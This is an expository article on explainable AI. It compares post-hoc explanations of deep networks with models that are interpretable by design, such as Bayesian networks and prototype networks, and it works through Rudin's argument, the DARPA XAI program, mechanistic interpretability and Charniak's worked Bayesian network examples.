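# Causal Bayesian networks and prototype networks as explainable alternatives to deep learning

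## What makes a model opaque and what an explanation has to do

Explainable artificial intelligence studies how people can understand the outputs of machine learning systems and how to build systems that make this possible. Much of its recent work concerns deep networks, the models behind image recognition and most other current AI. When a deep network is too hard to understand for some purpose, researchers often propose a different kind of model. Two such proposals are causal Bayesian networks, which represent in a graph what influences what, and prototype networks, which classify an image by comparing parts of it with stored training examples.

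### Deep networks and opacity

A machine learning model is a formula whose numbers come from data. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, give a small example. An imaginary researcher wants to predict the mathematics grades of Portuguese school students, on a scale from 0 to 20, from their grades in Portuguese. On real data, a linear model comes out as

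predicted mathematics grade = 10.46 + 0.77 × (Portuguese grade − 12.55)

where 12.55 is the average Portuguese grade. Both fitted numbers have a plain meaning. A student who is average in Portuguese gets a prediction of 10.46, and each extra point in Portuguese adds 0.77.

The researcher then tries a neural network with three layers, using everything on file about each student:

prediction = σ₃(W₃ σ₂(W₂ σ₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃)

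Here x is the list of inputs. Each W is a table of numbers called weights, each b is a list of numbers to add, and each σ is a simple function such as "replace negative numbers with zero". A layer multiplies its input by W, adds b, applies σ and passes the result to the next layer. A deep network is a neural network with many such layers. Training starts from arbitrary weights, then repeatedly compares the predictions with the right answers and shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error.

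On students outside the training data, the mean squared error drops from 16.0 for the linear model to 8.9 for the network. The network also had far more inputs, so its form does not explain all of the improvement. But its weights can no longer be interpreted individually. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that a high weight in the first layer may raise the prediction, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on all the other weights.

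In an image classifier, the inputs are pixel values, and each layer turns the image into a new list of numbers, or vector. The space of these vectors is the network's latent space. Images that the network treats alike tend to lie close together in this space, but its dimensions need not match anything a person would name. Freiesleben and colleagues show one unit of a well-known image network that responds strongly to cat heads, car bodies and bees.

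Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, object to the term "black box" because researchers understand the mathematics of these models and can look up every weight. They lack a way to connect those millions or billions of numbers to the things people care about, such as why the model mistook a cat for a dog. A single prediction can take millions of multiplications, and a person has no chance of following them all, according to *Methods Overview*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*. So a model is opaque when people can inspect and carry out its calculation but cannot follow or summarise it. A simple formula that a company keeps secret is not opaque in this sense. Opacity also depends on a model's size as much as on its type. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argues that a linear model with enough inputs, or a deep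 enough decision tree, can be harder to grasp than a compact neural network.

### Explaining afterwards or by design

One response to opacity is to leave the network as it is and add a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of a finished model's output that a separate method produces after training. For images, the usual example is the saliency map. For each pixel, the method computes how much the score for a class, such as "dog", would change if that pixel changed very slightly, and it shows the most influential pixels as the brightest. In the maps that Rudner and Toner reproduce, the bright area for a dog lies on the dog, while the bright area for a sailboat lies partly on the ocean. This matters because a classifier that relies on water may fail to recognize a boat on land. A saliency map is only a local account, and Lipton warns that moving a single pixel may produce a very different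 map.

Post-hoc methods are attractive because they don't reduce the network's accuracy. The alternative is to train a model that is interpretable by design, meaning that its explanation is part of the calculation that yields the output. The difference can be subtle. Lipton describes a post-hoc method that takes a network's vector for a new case, finds the training cases nearest to it in latent space, and shows them to the user as similar examples. The examples may well be informative, but the network didn't use the comparison with them to compute its output, whereas a model that is interpretable by design would have.

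A Bayesian network is a graph with a node for each variable and arrows between nodes that never form a loop. Each variable has a table of conditional probabilities, and the graph and tables together determine the probability of every combination of values. In a causal Bayesian network, the arrows also show what would change if someone set a variable from outside. An arrow from smoking to lung cancer then means that making people stop smoking would change their risk of the disease.

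A prototype network is a deep network that classifies an input by its weighted similarity to prototypes, which are stored vectors in latent space, usually tied to patches of training images. For example, it might identify a bird's species because one patch of a photograph resembles a stored wing and another a stored beak. *Methods Overview* lists one prototype network, ProtoViT, among models that are interpretable by design. However, an ordinary deep network inside the model still computes the vectors, so that part of the calculation remains as opaque as before.

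### Why this output, and why this event

People who ask for an explanation may want to know why the model gave a certain output or why something happened in the world. It is easy to mistake an answer to one question for an answer to the other.

The Epic sepsis model, part of widely used American medical records software, flags hospital patients at high risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes, and at the University of Michigan's medical center a score of six or more sets off an alert. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined 77,582 hospital stays there, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They estimated the probability that a patient with sepsis got a higher score than a patient without it, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The probability was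 0.87 when they used scores from the whole stay and 0.62 when they used only scores from before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47 when they also excluded every score that came after clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate measurement.

Early scores are based on less data, so the drop alone does not show what the model relies on. But Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, suspects that some of the model's inputs encode clinicians' suspicion of sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). Other hospital data make this plausible. *Predicting Adverse Outcomes for Febrile Patients in the Emergency Department* describes a model that predicts how patients with fever will fare from which laboratory tests doctors have ordered, without using the results. *Using routinely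 collected clinical data for circadian medicine* reports that the hour at which someone orders a test sometimes predicts death better than the result does.

Suppose a patient's score passes six shortly after a doctor orders a blood culture. If Wiens is right, the presence of that order in the record may fully explain why the model flagged the patient, but it doesn't explain why the patient is ill. The patient has an infection, which caused the symptoms that led the doctor to order the test. Deleting the order from the record would lower the score but would not change the patient's condition.

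Opacity does not cause this gap. The Epic model is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs much as the linear model of school grades does. Epic keeps the model proprietary, but publishing every weight would only show how the model makes its predictions, without explaining the disease.

Both questions are causal, in a way, but they concern different systems. Karimi (2026), in *Position*, distinguishes three kinds of question, about the world that produced the data, about how the model works, and about a single decision, and argues that each needs a causal model of the system it concerns. Changing an entry in the record intervenes on the model's input, while treating the infection intervenes on the patient. Many post-hoc methods make neither intervention and only divide a prediction into a contribution from each input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls mistaking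 these contributions for causal effects a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes settings.

### Who asks, and for what

Developers and doctors mostly want explanations so that they can find errors. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. A less accurate system produced readable rules, including one that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Sending them home because of that rule could have killed them. The project's researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew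 how to fix that error but not how to find any others, so they chose a logistic regression for use on patients.

Caruana and colleagues suggest correcting such a term by hand. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, think this misses the real fault. The model had correctly learned a patient's chance of survival with the usual hospital care, but its users wanted to know the chance without it. This seems right, and it shows a limit of readability. Readers could see from the rule that something was wrong, but they needed outside knowledge of how hospitals treat asthmatics to identify the problem.

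People affected by a decision may want to contest it. Rudner and Toner mention a job candidate who sues for discrimination and a bank customer who asks about a low credit limit. Such a person needs the truth about the model, including any mistaken assumptions about the world built into it. Lipton adds that the explanation must rest on claims that someone could show to be false, and that there must be a way to change the decision if they are. However, the factors that change a model's output are not always the ones that matter. Lipton notes that borrowers can improve their credit scores by asking for higher credit lines while spending as before, which does nothing for their ability to repay.

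Scientists use models to learn about their subject, such as crop yields or rainfall. Freiesleben and colleagues complain that interpretability research often confuses this aim with auditing the model. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) shows that the two aims can require different calculations. It compares two ways of dividing a prediction among its inputs and finds that one works better for credit risk and the other for biological discovery. Even an explanation that is true to the data gives only associations, which can change with the model's other inputs. In Lipton's example, vaccination may be associated with a higher or lower risk of flu, depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and weak immunity.

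### Three tests for an explanation

It makes sense to ask which question an explanation answers, whether it is faithful to the model, and whether a person can use it.

The first test of an explanation is which question it answers, because the other tests depend on that. A saliency map describes the model. Using it to support a claim about the world requires further assumptions, for instance that no confounder (a common cause of two variables) is producing the pattern. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) argues that, without evidence of causal structure, feature contributions like these can at best suggest hypotheses.

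A faithful explanation reports what the model used to reach its output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and a persuasive explanation that has little to do with how the model calculated it. This may be the worst case, because the judge would act on the explanation. Human approval therefore cannot show that an explanation is faithful. One check that doesn't rely on human approval is to erase the parts of the input that the explanation ranks highest and see whether the output changes. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explanation of a complex model to pass every such check, and want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness instead. They apply the same standard to models that are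 interpretable by design, and regard the faithfulness of these models as a claim "that needs to be verified before it can be trusted".

Whether a person can use an explanation depends on the person and the task, but one part of it is measurable. Simulatability is how well a person can predict the model's output from its explanation. In a typical experiment, participants see the input and the explanation, but not the model, and say what they think the output was. (Lipton uses the word more strictly, for a model simple enough that a person could work through the whole calculation in reasonable time.)

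An explanation can be useful without being at all faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text to explain its outputs. When the output is correct, it highlights random meaningful words, and when the output is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. People would soon learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions as a result, even though the highlighting had nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

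## The argument for models that explain themselves

### DARPA's program

In August 2016 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, invited proposals for a program on explainable AI. Gunning's slides for applicants, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), included a chart of common types of model by accuracy and explainability. Deep learning was at the accurate end, decision trees were at the explainable end, and Bayesian networks (labeled "Bayesian belief nets") were on the more explainable side. Gunning marked the chart "notional" because it was not based on measurements.

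DARPA wanted models that were both accurate and explainable, and it proposed three ways to get them. Researchers could change deep networks so that they learned more explainable features, develop "more structured, interpretable, causal models", or treat a finished model as a black box and infer a simpler model from its behavior.

Eleven teams began building systems in May 2017. One of them, led by Charles River Analytics, used causal models to explain deep networks rather than replace them. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, describes how the team looked for concepts inside a network that a user would recognize, added or removed them, and built a causal model of how this changed the output. Because this is a causal model of the network, it is a post-hoc explanation and doesn't show what causes what in the world.

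DARPA's Explainable AI program ended in 2021. Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) review it in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*. They had assumed a tension between accuracy and explainability, but found evidence that explainability can improve accuracy. They suggest that training a system to produce explanations gives it more to learn from, though they don't expect accuracy to improve every time. They also conclude that no single method suits everyone, because different users need different explanations.

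*Explainable AI (XAI)*, by the program's last manager, Turek, gives an example of such an improvement. One technique compares the evidence behind a classifier's decision with the evidence the classifier relied on in training, and corrects some of its mistakes. It raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% on photographs of birds and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. However, the technique was added to an ordinary deep network, so the result doesn't show that people can replace deep networks without losing accuracy.

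About 12,700 people took part in the program's user studies. They preferred systems that gave explanations, but Turek reports that explanations improved their performance only when the task was hard enough, and that the effort of interpreting them could make it worse. In one study, radiologists saw example images chosen to explain how an algorithm detects a collapsed lung. They were better at predicting the algorithm's answer than whether the patient had the condition.

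### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018), a computer scientist at Duke University, makes the best-known case against this kind of research in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She complains that DARPA's chart has no units on its axes and no data behind it. She also asks which algorithms such a chart could fairly compare, since comparing a decision tree method from 1984 with deep learning from 2018 would be a poor way to judge interpretable models. She thinks belief in the trade-off has kept many researchers from even trying to build an interpretable model.

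Her conclusion is that people who make high-stakes decisions should stop explaining opaque models and use models that are interpretable by design. The argument has four premises:

1. High-stakes decisions need reasons that people can check.
2. A post-hoc explanation of an opaque model must sometimes be wrong about the model.
3. The explanation of an interpretable model is the model's own calculation.
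4. Interpretable models need not be less accurate.

If all four are true, an opaque model with an added explanation has disadvantages and no advantage. Rudin therefore suggests a ban on deploying black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker rule would require organizations that introduce black boxes to report the accuracy of interpretable models on the same task. Both rules depend heavily on the claim about accuracy. If interpretable models were clearly less accurate, people would have to decide how many extra errors an explanation is worth.

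### Do high-stakes decisions need reasons?

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It requires more than 130 pieces of information about a person. If clerks have a 1% chance of mistyping each one, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current crime, which judges are supposed to take into account separately. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this, but they would if they could read the formula.

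But this is mainly an argument against secrecy. Rudin notes that, going by its documentation, COMPAS would be interpretable if its owner published it. A better example of the danger of opacity is a neural network for chest X-rays that had learned to rely on the word "portable" in the image, which indicates the type of X-ray machine. Rudin thinks an interpretable model would have exposed the problem, but she adds that even a post-hoc explanation would have done so. This weakens the example as a reason to prefer interpretable models to post-hoc explanations.

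The philosopher Alex John London doubts that medicine needs explanations as much as critics of black boxes suppose. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) summarize his argument and reply to it in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and no one is sure why lithium stabilizes mood. Patients care more that a treatment works than that their doctor knows why. A less accurate model will harm some patients, so London considers a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice" unless there is good evidence of benefits that make up for the harm.

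Hatherley and colleagues reply that an accurate output doesn't help a patient until a doctor interprets it and acts on it. Experts often reject an algorithm's advice even after seeing it perform well, and more often when it seems opaque. Accuracy may also matter less for some uses. In one study, a pathologist only wanted the system to point out suspicious areas, which the pathologist would then examine anyway. A less accurate model that doctors understand could therefore lead to better treatment.

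This reply shows that accuracy isn't enough, but it doesn't show that interpretability supplies what is missing. It is also less opposed to London's view than it seems. Drug trials measure what happens to patients, and a trial could likewise compare the patients of doctors who use an opaque model with the patients of doctors who use an interpretable one. If the opaque model led to better health, withholding it would be hard to justify.

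The demand for reasons is stronger when someone needs to contest a decision. Good average accuracy doesn't help a defendant whose form contains a typing error. The demand for reasons is also stronger when no person reviews the output. Blackman reviews the arguments on both sides in medicine and finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

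### Can an approximate explanation be enough?

Rudin writes that "Explanations must be wrong". She means by an explanation a second, simpler model that imitates the original model. If the imitation were completely faithful, it would be the same as the original, and no one would need the original. If it agrees with the original only 90% of the time, it is wrong in a tenth of cases, and users don't know which ones.

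Even an imitation that matched a model's every output could use different features. In US data, age and criminal history are correlated with race, so an imitation that uses race could reproduce the predictions of a model that uses only age and criminal history. People would then wrongly conclude that the model uses race. Rudin thinks the news organization ProPublica made this kind of mistake with COMPAS after fitting its own linear model.

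The argument succeeds against explanations that imitate the model, but an explanation can be true without reproducing the whole model. For example, it may be true that a sepsis score rises when a doctor orders a blood culture, even though this alone doesn't determine anyone's score. Rudin answers that such explanations often leave out too much. She shows two nearly identical saliency maps for one photograph of a dog, the first for the class "Siberian husky" and the second for "transverse flute". Both maps may correctly show which parts of the photograph the network used as evidence, but they don't show why it scored one class higher than the other.

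This matters more for some uses than others. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) cites an experiment in which radiologists used a model to look for lung lesions in X-rays. They were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when they also saw saliency maps, because they were more likely to follow the model when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong. In another experiment, post-hoc explanations helped people predict how changing a model's input would change its output.

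They also cite much less encouraging results. Post-hoc methods have produced reassuring explanations for untrained networks. Uninformative explanations can increase people's trust about as much as real ones, and in some cases people made worse decisions with explanations than without them. So an approximate explanation can help, as the radiology result shows, but we can't assume that it will.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) compares post-hoc explanations to the simplifications in scientific models, which are strictly false but useful as long as people remember where they are inaccurate. That condition is difficult to meet here. A physicist who ignores friction usually knows when friction matters, but someone using Rudin's example of an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time doesn't know which cases belong to the other 10%. A radiologist can at least look at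 the X-ray again, whereas a defendant who wants to challenge a score has nothing comparable to look at.

### Can researchers read the network itself?

In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to work out what the parts of a trained network do and how they combine to produce its outputs. It is the main alternative to replacing deep networks, since it would let people keep the network and still understand it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats it as a third kind of explanation, distinct from post-hoc explanation and explainability by design, because researchers look for structure that is actually in the model rather than an account that only fits the outputs.

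An experiment in *Sparse Transformer* (2026) shows how this works. A small language model reads "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to" and gives the word "eat" a probability of 0.98. The researchers rank the model's neurons (its individual units) by how much each one affects this probability, then assemble a group of them, known as a circuit. They switch off everything else to see whether the circuit alone still produces the output, and they switch off the circuit to see whether the output collapses. In 14 of 15 further examples, they found a circuit of at most 50 neurons that scored at least 0.95 on the first test. The median circuit had 12 neurons.

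This is better evidence than a plausible-looking picture, because the researchers intervened on the network and measured the effect. However, they built this model to be easy to inspect, so it is something of a compromise between the two strategies. Each circuit also explains only one output.

Results on ordinary networks are more doubtful. A popular method trains a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the first network's vectors as combinations of a few features that people can label. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) cites two findings against this method. Features from networks with random weights get interpretability scores similar to those from trained networks, so a good score doesn't show that the features reflect anything the network has learned. And two sparse autoencoders trained on the same network and the same data can find different features. In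 *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask more broadly whether mechanistic interpretability's own criteria guarantee a unique explanation for a given behavior.

The claim that explanations must be wrong doesn't apply to mechanistic interpretability, because a circuit is part of the network rather than an imitation of it, and a description of a part can be true without replacing the whole. But a particular explanation may still be wrong. According to *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026), current methods "approximate faithfulness rather than enforce it structurally". *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) is optimistic about the field, but lists among its open problems how to apply the methods to the largest models, how to evaluate the results, and how much of such a network a person could understand.

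### When the explanation is the calculation

Some models need no second account. An algorithm called CORELS produced the following model from data on people in Broward County, Florida, which Rudin presents as an alternative to COMPAS:

- If the person is 18 to 20 years old and male, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
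- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

This is the entire model. Anyone can apply it, find a mistake in the recorded age or number of offenses, or object that it treats young men differently from young women. Its explanation is faithful because it is identical to the calculation.

That advantage disappears if the list becomes too long. CORELS keeps it short by searching for the list that minimizes

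share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of a rule. With λ = 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be worth including. Rudin notes that methods without a good search of this kind may use 200 conditions where 5 would be just as accurate. A list that long would be opaque, even though nothing in it is hidden.

A short calculation can also be hard to understand if its terms are unclear. Rudin says that the prototypes and the weighted similarities to them are a prototype network's actual computations. This is true of the final step, which adds up the similarities, but the backbone, the deep network inside the model, produces the vectors being compared. A user may see two patches of feathers and a high similarity score without knowing whether the network responded to their color, their texture or something else.

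Earlier claims about attention weights give reason for caution. Many language models use these weights to determine how much each word contributes at a given step, and researchers often presented them as built-in explanations. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) lists them among the supposedly interpretable designs that later turned out not to give faithful explanations. The weights are part of the calculation, but it was a mistake to assume that this one visible part accounted for the output.

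Even a completely faithful explanation only answers questions about the model, not about the world. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that only outside evidence, such as an experiment on the thing itself or an independently supported theory, can close this gap, however accurate the model's predictions or faithful its explanations. Their argument concerns opaque models, including circuit-level accounts of them, but it also seems to apply to the four lines above, which show exactly why the model predicts an arrest but not why people get arrested.

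### Do interpretable models have to be less accurate?

Rudin calls it a myth that there is necessarily a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, though she doesn't claim that simple models are always as good as complex ones. Her argument is mainly about structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with columns for age, income and past offenses. The CORELS model is about as accurate as COMPAS on the Florida data. In a 2018 competition on predicting who would repay credit, the organizers asked for black boxes with explanations, but interpretable models performed just as well.

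Her work on New York City's power grid suggests that interpretability can even improve predictions. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. But engineers could read the simple models, so they could find errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data were generated. Correcting these improved the predictions far more than changing the algorithm did, a benefit that a comparison on fixed data would miss.

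Rudin also has a theoretical reason to expect accurate simple models. For a given dataset, the Rashomon set contains every model whose error is close to the lowest achievable:

error of the model ≤ error of the best model + ε

The Rashomon set, named after the film, contains all models whose error rate is within a chosen margin, ε, of the best model's. If the best model is wrong 30% of the time and ε is one percentage point, the set contains all models that are wrong at most 31% of the time. When data are limited and noisy, very different models can fit them almost equally well, so the set is large. A large and varied set probably includes some simple models, but this isn't guaranteed for every problem, and finding one may take a lot of computation.

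Rudin has since strengthened the argument. In Scallan's interview *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (August 2026), she says that data on loans, criminal risk and many health problems are too noisy to support complex models. She and her collaborators have proved several results showing that, under very general conditions, simple models perform as well as complex ones when the data are noisy. Noise makes it harder to tell statistically whether a complex model is really better.

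Rudin also tells Scallan that a variable can be important in one model in the Rashomon set and unimportant in another that is equally good. Reading a single interpretable model therefore shows which variables that model uses, but not which ones matter in general. Rudin's solution is to examine the whole set to see which variables every good model needs.

These arguments don't carry over easily to images. A single pixel means nothing on its own, so a model that uses only a few pixels is no easier to understand. The noise argument is also weaker, because whether someone will repay a loan depends on events that no application form records, while a clear photograph of a bird usually contains enough to identify the species. Rudin acknowledges that deep learning brought major gains in image recognition. Her evidence that interpretable models can be as accurate on images comes from particular models,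 with no general theory behind it. She reports that prototype networks are about as accurate as the networks they came from, though harder to train.

### What each kind of model has to show

The variables in a Bayesian network usually have names that people understand, and these networks are often used on tables of noisy data, where there is good reason to expect simple models to do well. Their supporters still have to show that a given network is small enough to follow and accurate enough for its task. If they read its arrows as causes, they also need evidence from outside the network, because Rudin's argument is about faithfulness to the model and does not support claims about the world.

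Prototype networks require more evidence about the model itself. Their backbone is still opaque, so developers have to show that the patches a user sees are the ones the network compared. They also have to measure accuracy separately on each task. If the patches are misleading, a prototype network has the same problem as the post-hoc explanations it was meant to replace.

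## How a Bayesian network represents and updates beliefs

### A graph and its tables

*Bayesian Networks without Tears* (Charniak, 1991) explains Bayesian networks with a small household example. Charniak comes home at night and wants to know whether his family is out before he tries the doors. His wife often turns on an outdoor light when she leaves, but she sometimes turns it on for a guest. The dog goes into the yard when nobody is home or when it has bowel trouble, and Charniak can usually hear it barking there.

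Each of these five facts is a node, and an arrow runs from one node to another where the first directly affects the second. The nodes with arrows into a node are its parents. Every node has a conditional probability table, which gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of its parents' values. With Charniak's numbers, the whole network is:

| Node | Parents | Probability of "yes" |
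|---|---|---|
| Family out | none | 0.15 |
| Bowel trouble | none | 0.01 |
| Light on | Family out | 0.60 if the family is out, 0.05 if not |
| Dog in yard | Family out, bowel trouble | 0.99 if both, 0.90 if only the family is out, 0.97 if only bowel trouble, 0.30 if neither |
| Barking heard | Dog in yard | 0.70 if the dog is in the yard, 0.01 if not |

To find the probability of a complete situation, take the matching entry from each row and multiply the five entries. The probability that the family is out, the dog is well, the light is on, the dog is in the yard and Charniak hears barking is 0.15 × 0.99 × 0.60 × 0.90 × 0.70, or about 0.056. For variables x₁ to xₙ, the general formula is

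P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ)

where ∏ means "multiply the terms for all n variables". This is the factorization of the joint distribution, which is the complete list of probabilities for every combination of values.

Five yes-or-no variables have 32 possible combinations. Specifying their joint distribution directly takes 31 numbers, since the probabilities must add up to one, while the network needs only ten. The difference grows quickly as variables are added. When Charniak joins two copies of the graph into a ten-node network, the joint distribution takes 1,023 numbers to specify directly, and the network needs 21.

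To update on evidence, a program leaves the tables unchanged, keeps only the situations that match the evidence, and rescales their probabilities so that they add up to one. Before Charniak sees anything, the probability that the family is out is 0.15. Seeing the light on raises it to 0.68, and hearing no barking then lowers it to 0.50. On a large network there may be too many situations to add up one by one, so programs use shortcuts or approximations. Researchers often call the updated number a "belief", which Charniak points out is just a conditional probability given the evidence so far.

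A Bayesian network has no fixed inputs and outputs, unlike an image classifier, which only calculates from pixels to a label. Charniak could therefore also use this network to predict barking from the family's absence. Pearl and Russell (2010), in *Bayesian Networks*, explain this by describing the networks as "direct representations of the world, not of reasoning processes".

### Chains, forks and colliders

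The network needs so few numbers because most pairs of nodes have no arrow between them. Leaving out an arrow amounts to assuming a conditional independence. X and Y are conditionally independent given Z if, for someone who already knows Z, learning Y would not change the probability of X:

P(x | y, z) = P(x | z)

The arrangement of the arrows determines which variables are independent. In a chain, the arrows run from one variable through a second to a third, as from the family to the dog to the barking. Hearing a bark makes it more likely that the family is out. But if Charniak can see the dog in the yard, the probability of barking is 0.70 whether or not the family is out, so the bark gives no further information about the family.

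In a fork, one variable has arrows to two others. The family's absence affects both the light and the dog, so seeing the light on raises the probability that the dog is in the yard from 0.40 to 0.71. If Charniak already knows that the family is out, that probability is 0.90 whether the light is on or off.

In a collider, two arrows meet at the same variable, and the pattern is reversed. The family's absence and the dog's bowel trouble are independent until someone observes their common effect. Once Charniak sees the dog in the yard, the probability of bowel trouble is 2.5%. Learning that the family is at home raises it to 3.2%, because this rules out the more likely reason for the dog to be outside.

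*Graphical Models for Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning* (Pearl, 2014) gives a general rule, called d-separation, for reading larger graphs that combine these patterns. The evidence blocks a path if it includes the middle variable of a chain or fork on that path. A collider also blocks the path, unless the evidence includes the collider or a variable further along the arrows from it. If every path between two variables is blocked, they are conditionally independent given the evidence. Hearing a bark is therefore enough to make the family's absence and the bowel trouble dependent, because barking is evidence that the dog is outside.

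These assumptions can be wrong. If Charniak's dog barked more when it was alone, the network would need an arrow from the family's absence to the barking.

### Two diseases and one symptom

Colliders are common in diagnosis because different diseases often produce the same symptom. Suppose that 10% of patients have disease A and 5% have disease B, that neither disease makes the other more or less likely, and that a symptom appears exactly when a patient has at least one of them. The graph is A → symptom ← B, and there are four kinds of patient:

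| A | B | Symptom | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005 |
| yes | no | yes | 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.095 |
| no | yes | yes | 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045 |
| no | no | no | 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855 |

The probability of the symptom is 0.005 + 0.095 + 0.045 = 0.145. When a doctor sees the symptom, the bottom row drops out. Patients with A account for 0.100 of the remaining 0.145, so

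P(A | symptom) = 0.100 / 0.145 = 0.69

By the same calculation, the probability of B rises from 0.05 to 0.34. The two probabilities add up to more than one because some patients have both diseases.

Now a test shows that the patient has B. Only the rows with B remain. They add up to 0.050, of which patients who also have A account for 0.005:

P(A | symptom, B) = 0.005 / 0.050 = 0.10

Once the test shows that the patient has B, the probability of A returns to what it was before the symptom was observed. B is enough to produce the symptom, so the symptom is no longer evidence for A, an effect called explaining away. The patient could still have A, with the same probability as any other patient. If the test had ruled out B, A would have been certain.

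The return to exactly 0.10 happens because B always produces the symptom. If it only sometimes did, the symptom would remain weak evidence for A. Henrion and Druzdzel (2013), in *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning*, give the exact condition for explaining away. If A and B are independent causes of an observed effect C, learning that one is present lowers the probability of the other when

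P(C | both) × P(C | neither) < P(C | A only) × P(C | B only)

With the two diseases, the inequality is 1 × 0 < 1 × 1. If the left side is larger, learning that one cause is present makes the other more likely. For example, a fire needs both flammable material and a source of ignition, so someone who sees smoke and then finds flammable material has more reason to suspect a source of ignition.

Explaining away also seems to come naturally to people. In a study from the late 1980s, participants thought aloud about Harry, who starts sneezing in a new acquaintance's house and may have either a cold or an allergy to cats. Most said that paw prints on the furniture should make Harry think a cold less likely, and that a small dog barking next door should make it more likely again. Henrion and Druzdzel's network for this story follows the same pattern, with the probability of a cold rising from 0.08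 to 0.52 after the sneezing, falling to 0.27 after the paw prints and rising to 0.44 after the bark. The participants got the directions of these changes right but hardly ever used numbers.

### What a reader can check

A doctor can draw on experience to correct a single probability in the two-disease network before using it on any patient, but nobody could correct a single weight in a deep network this way. For example, the network sets the probability of the symptom to 1 for patients who have only A. A doctor who has often seen A without the symptom might change this to 0.8. The probability of A given the symptom then falls from 0.69 to 0.64, and the model does not need retraining.

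*Bayesian networks for interpretable machine learning and optimization* (Mihaljević, Bielza and Larrañaga, 2021) describes a project that used this property to compare experts. Forty-two neuroscientists classified 320 brain cells by type and shape, and researchers built a network from each neuroscientist's answers. The probability that a Martinotti cell, one of the types, is "ascending" was 47% in one network and 83% in another, so the researchers could see exactly what those two experts disagreed about.

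A reader who can check any entry may still be unable to follow the whole model. Mihaljević and colleagues consider a Bayesian network simulatable, in Lipton's strict sense, only if it isn't too large. Readable entries can also be false, as the history of a much larger network shows.

### Networks from experts and from data

Pathfinder was an early system that helped pathologists diagnose lymph node diseases. Researchers at Stanford and the University of Southern California began the project in 1983. *Toward Normative Expert Systems* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1992) reports that it covered more than 60 diseases and 130 features. Its probabilities were one expert's degrees of belief, those of Bharat Nathwani. Measuring thousands of them by experiment would have taken too much time and money, especially because some were around one in a million.

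The final network contained 74,854 probabilities, as Heckerman and Nathwani (1991) report in *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder*. Software calculated most of them from others, which left 13,736 for Nathwani to supply. Building the network took about 85 hours. An earlier version had taken 48 hours, but it treated all features as independent once the disease was known.

Heckerman and Nathwani compared the two versions on 53 cases that other pathologists had referred to Nathwani. Without knowing which version produced each result, Nathwani rated the newer one about a point higher on a scale from 0 to 10. These ratings are weak evidence of accuracy because they measured agreement with Nathwani's own beliefs, which were also the source of the probabilities. In a separate, more informative comparison with reference diagnoses, the newer version was at least as accurate as the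 expert.

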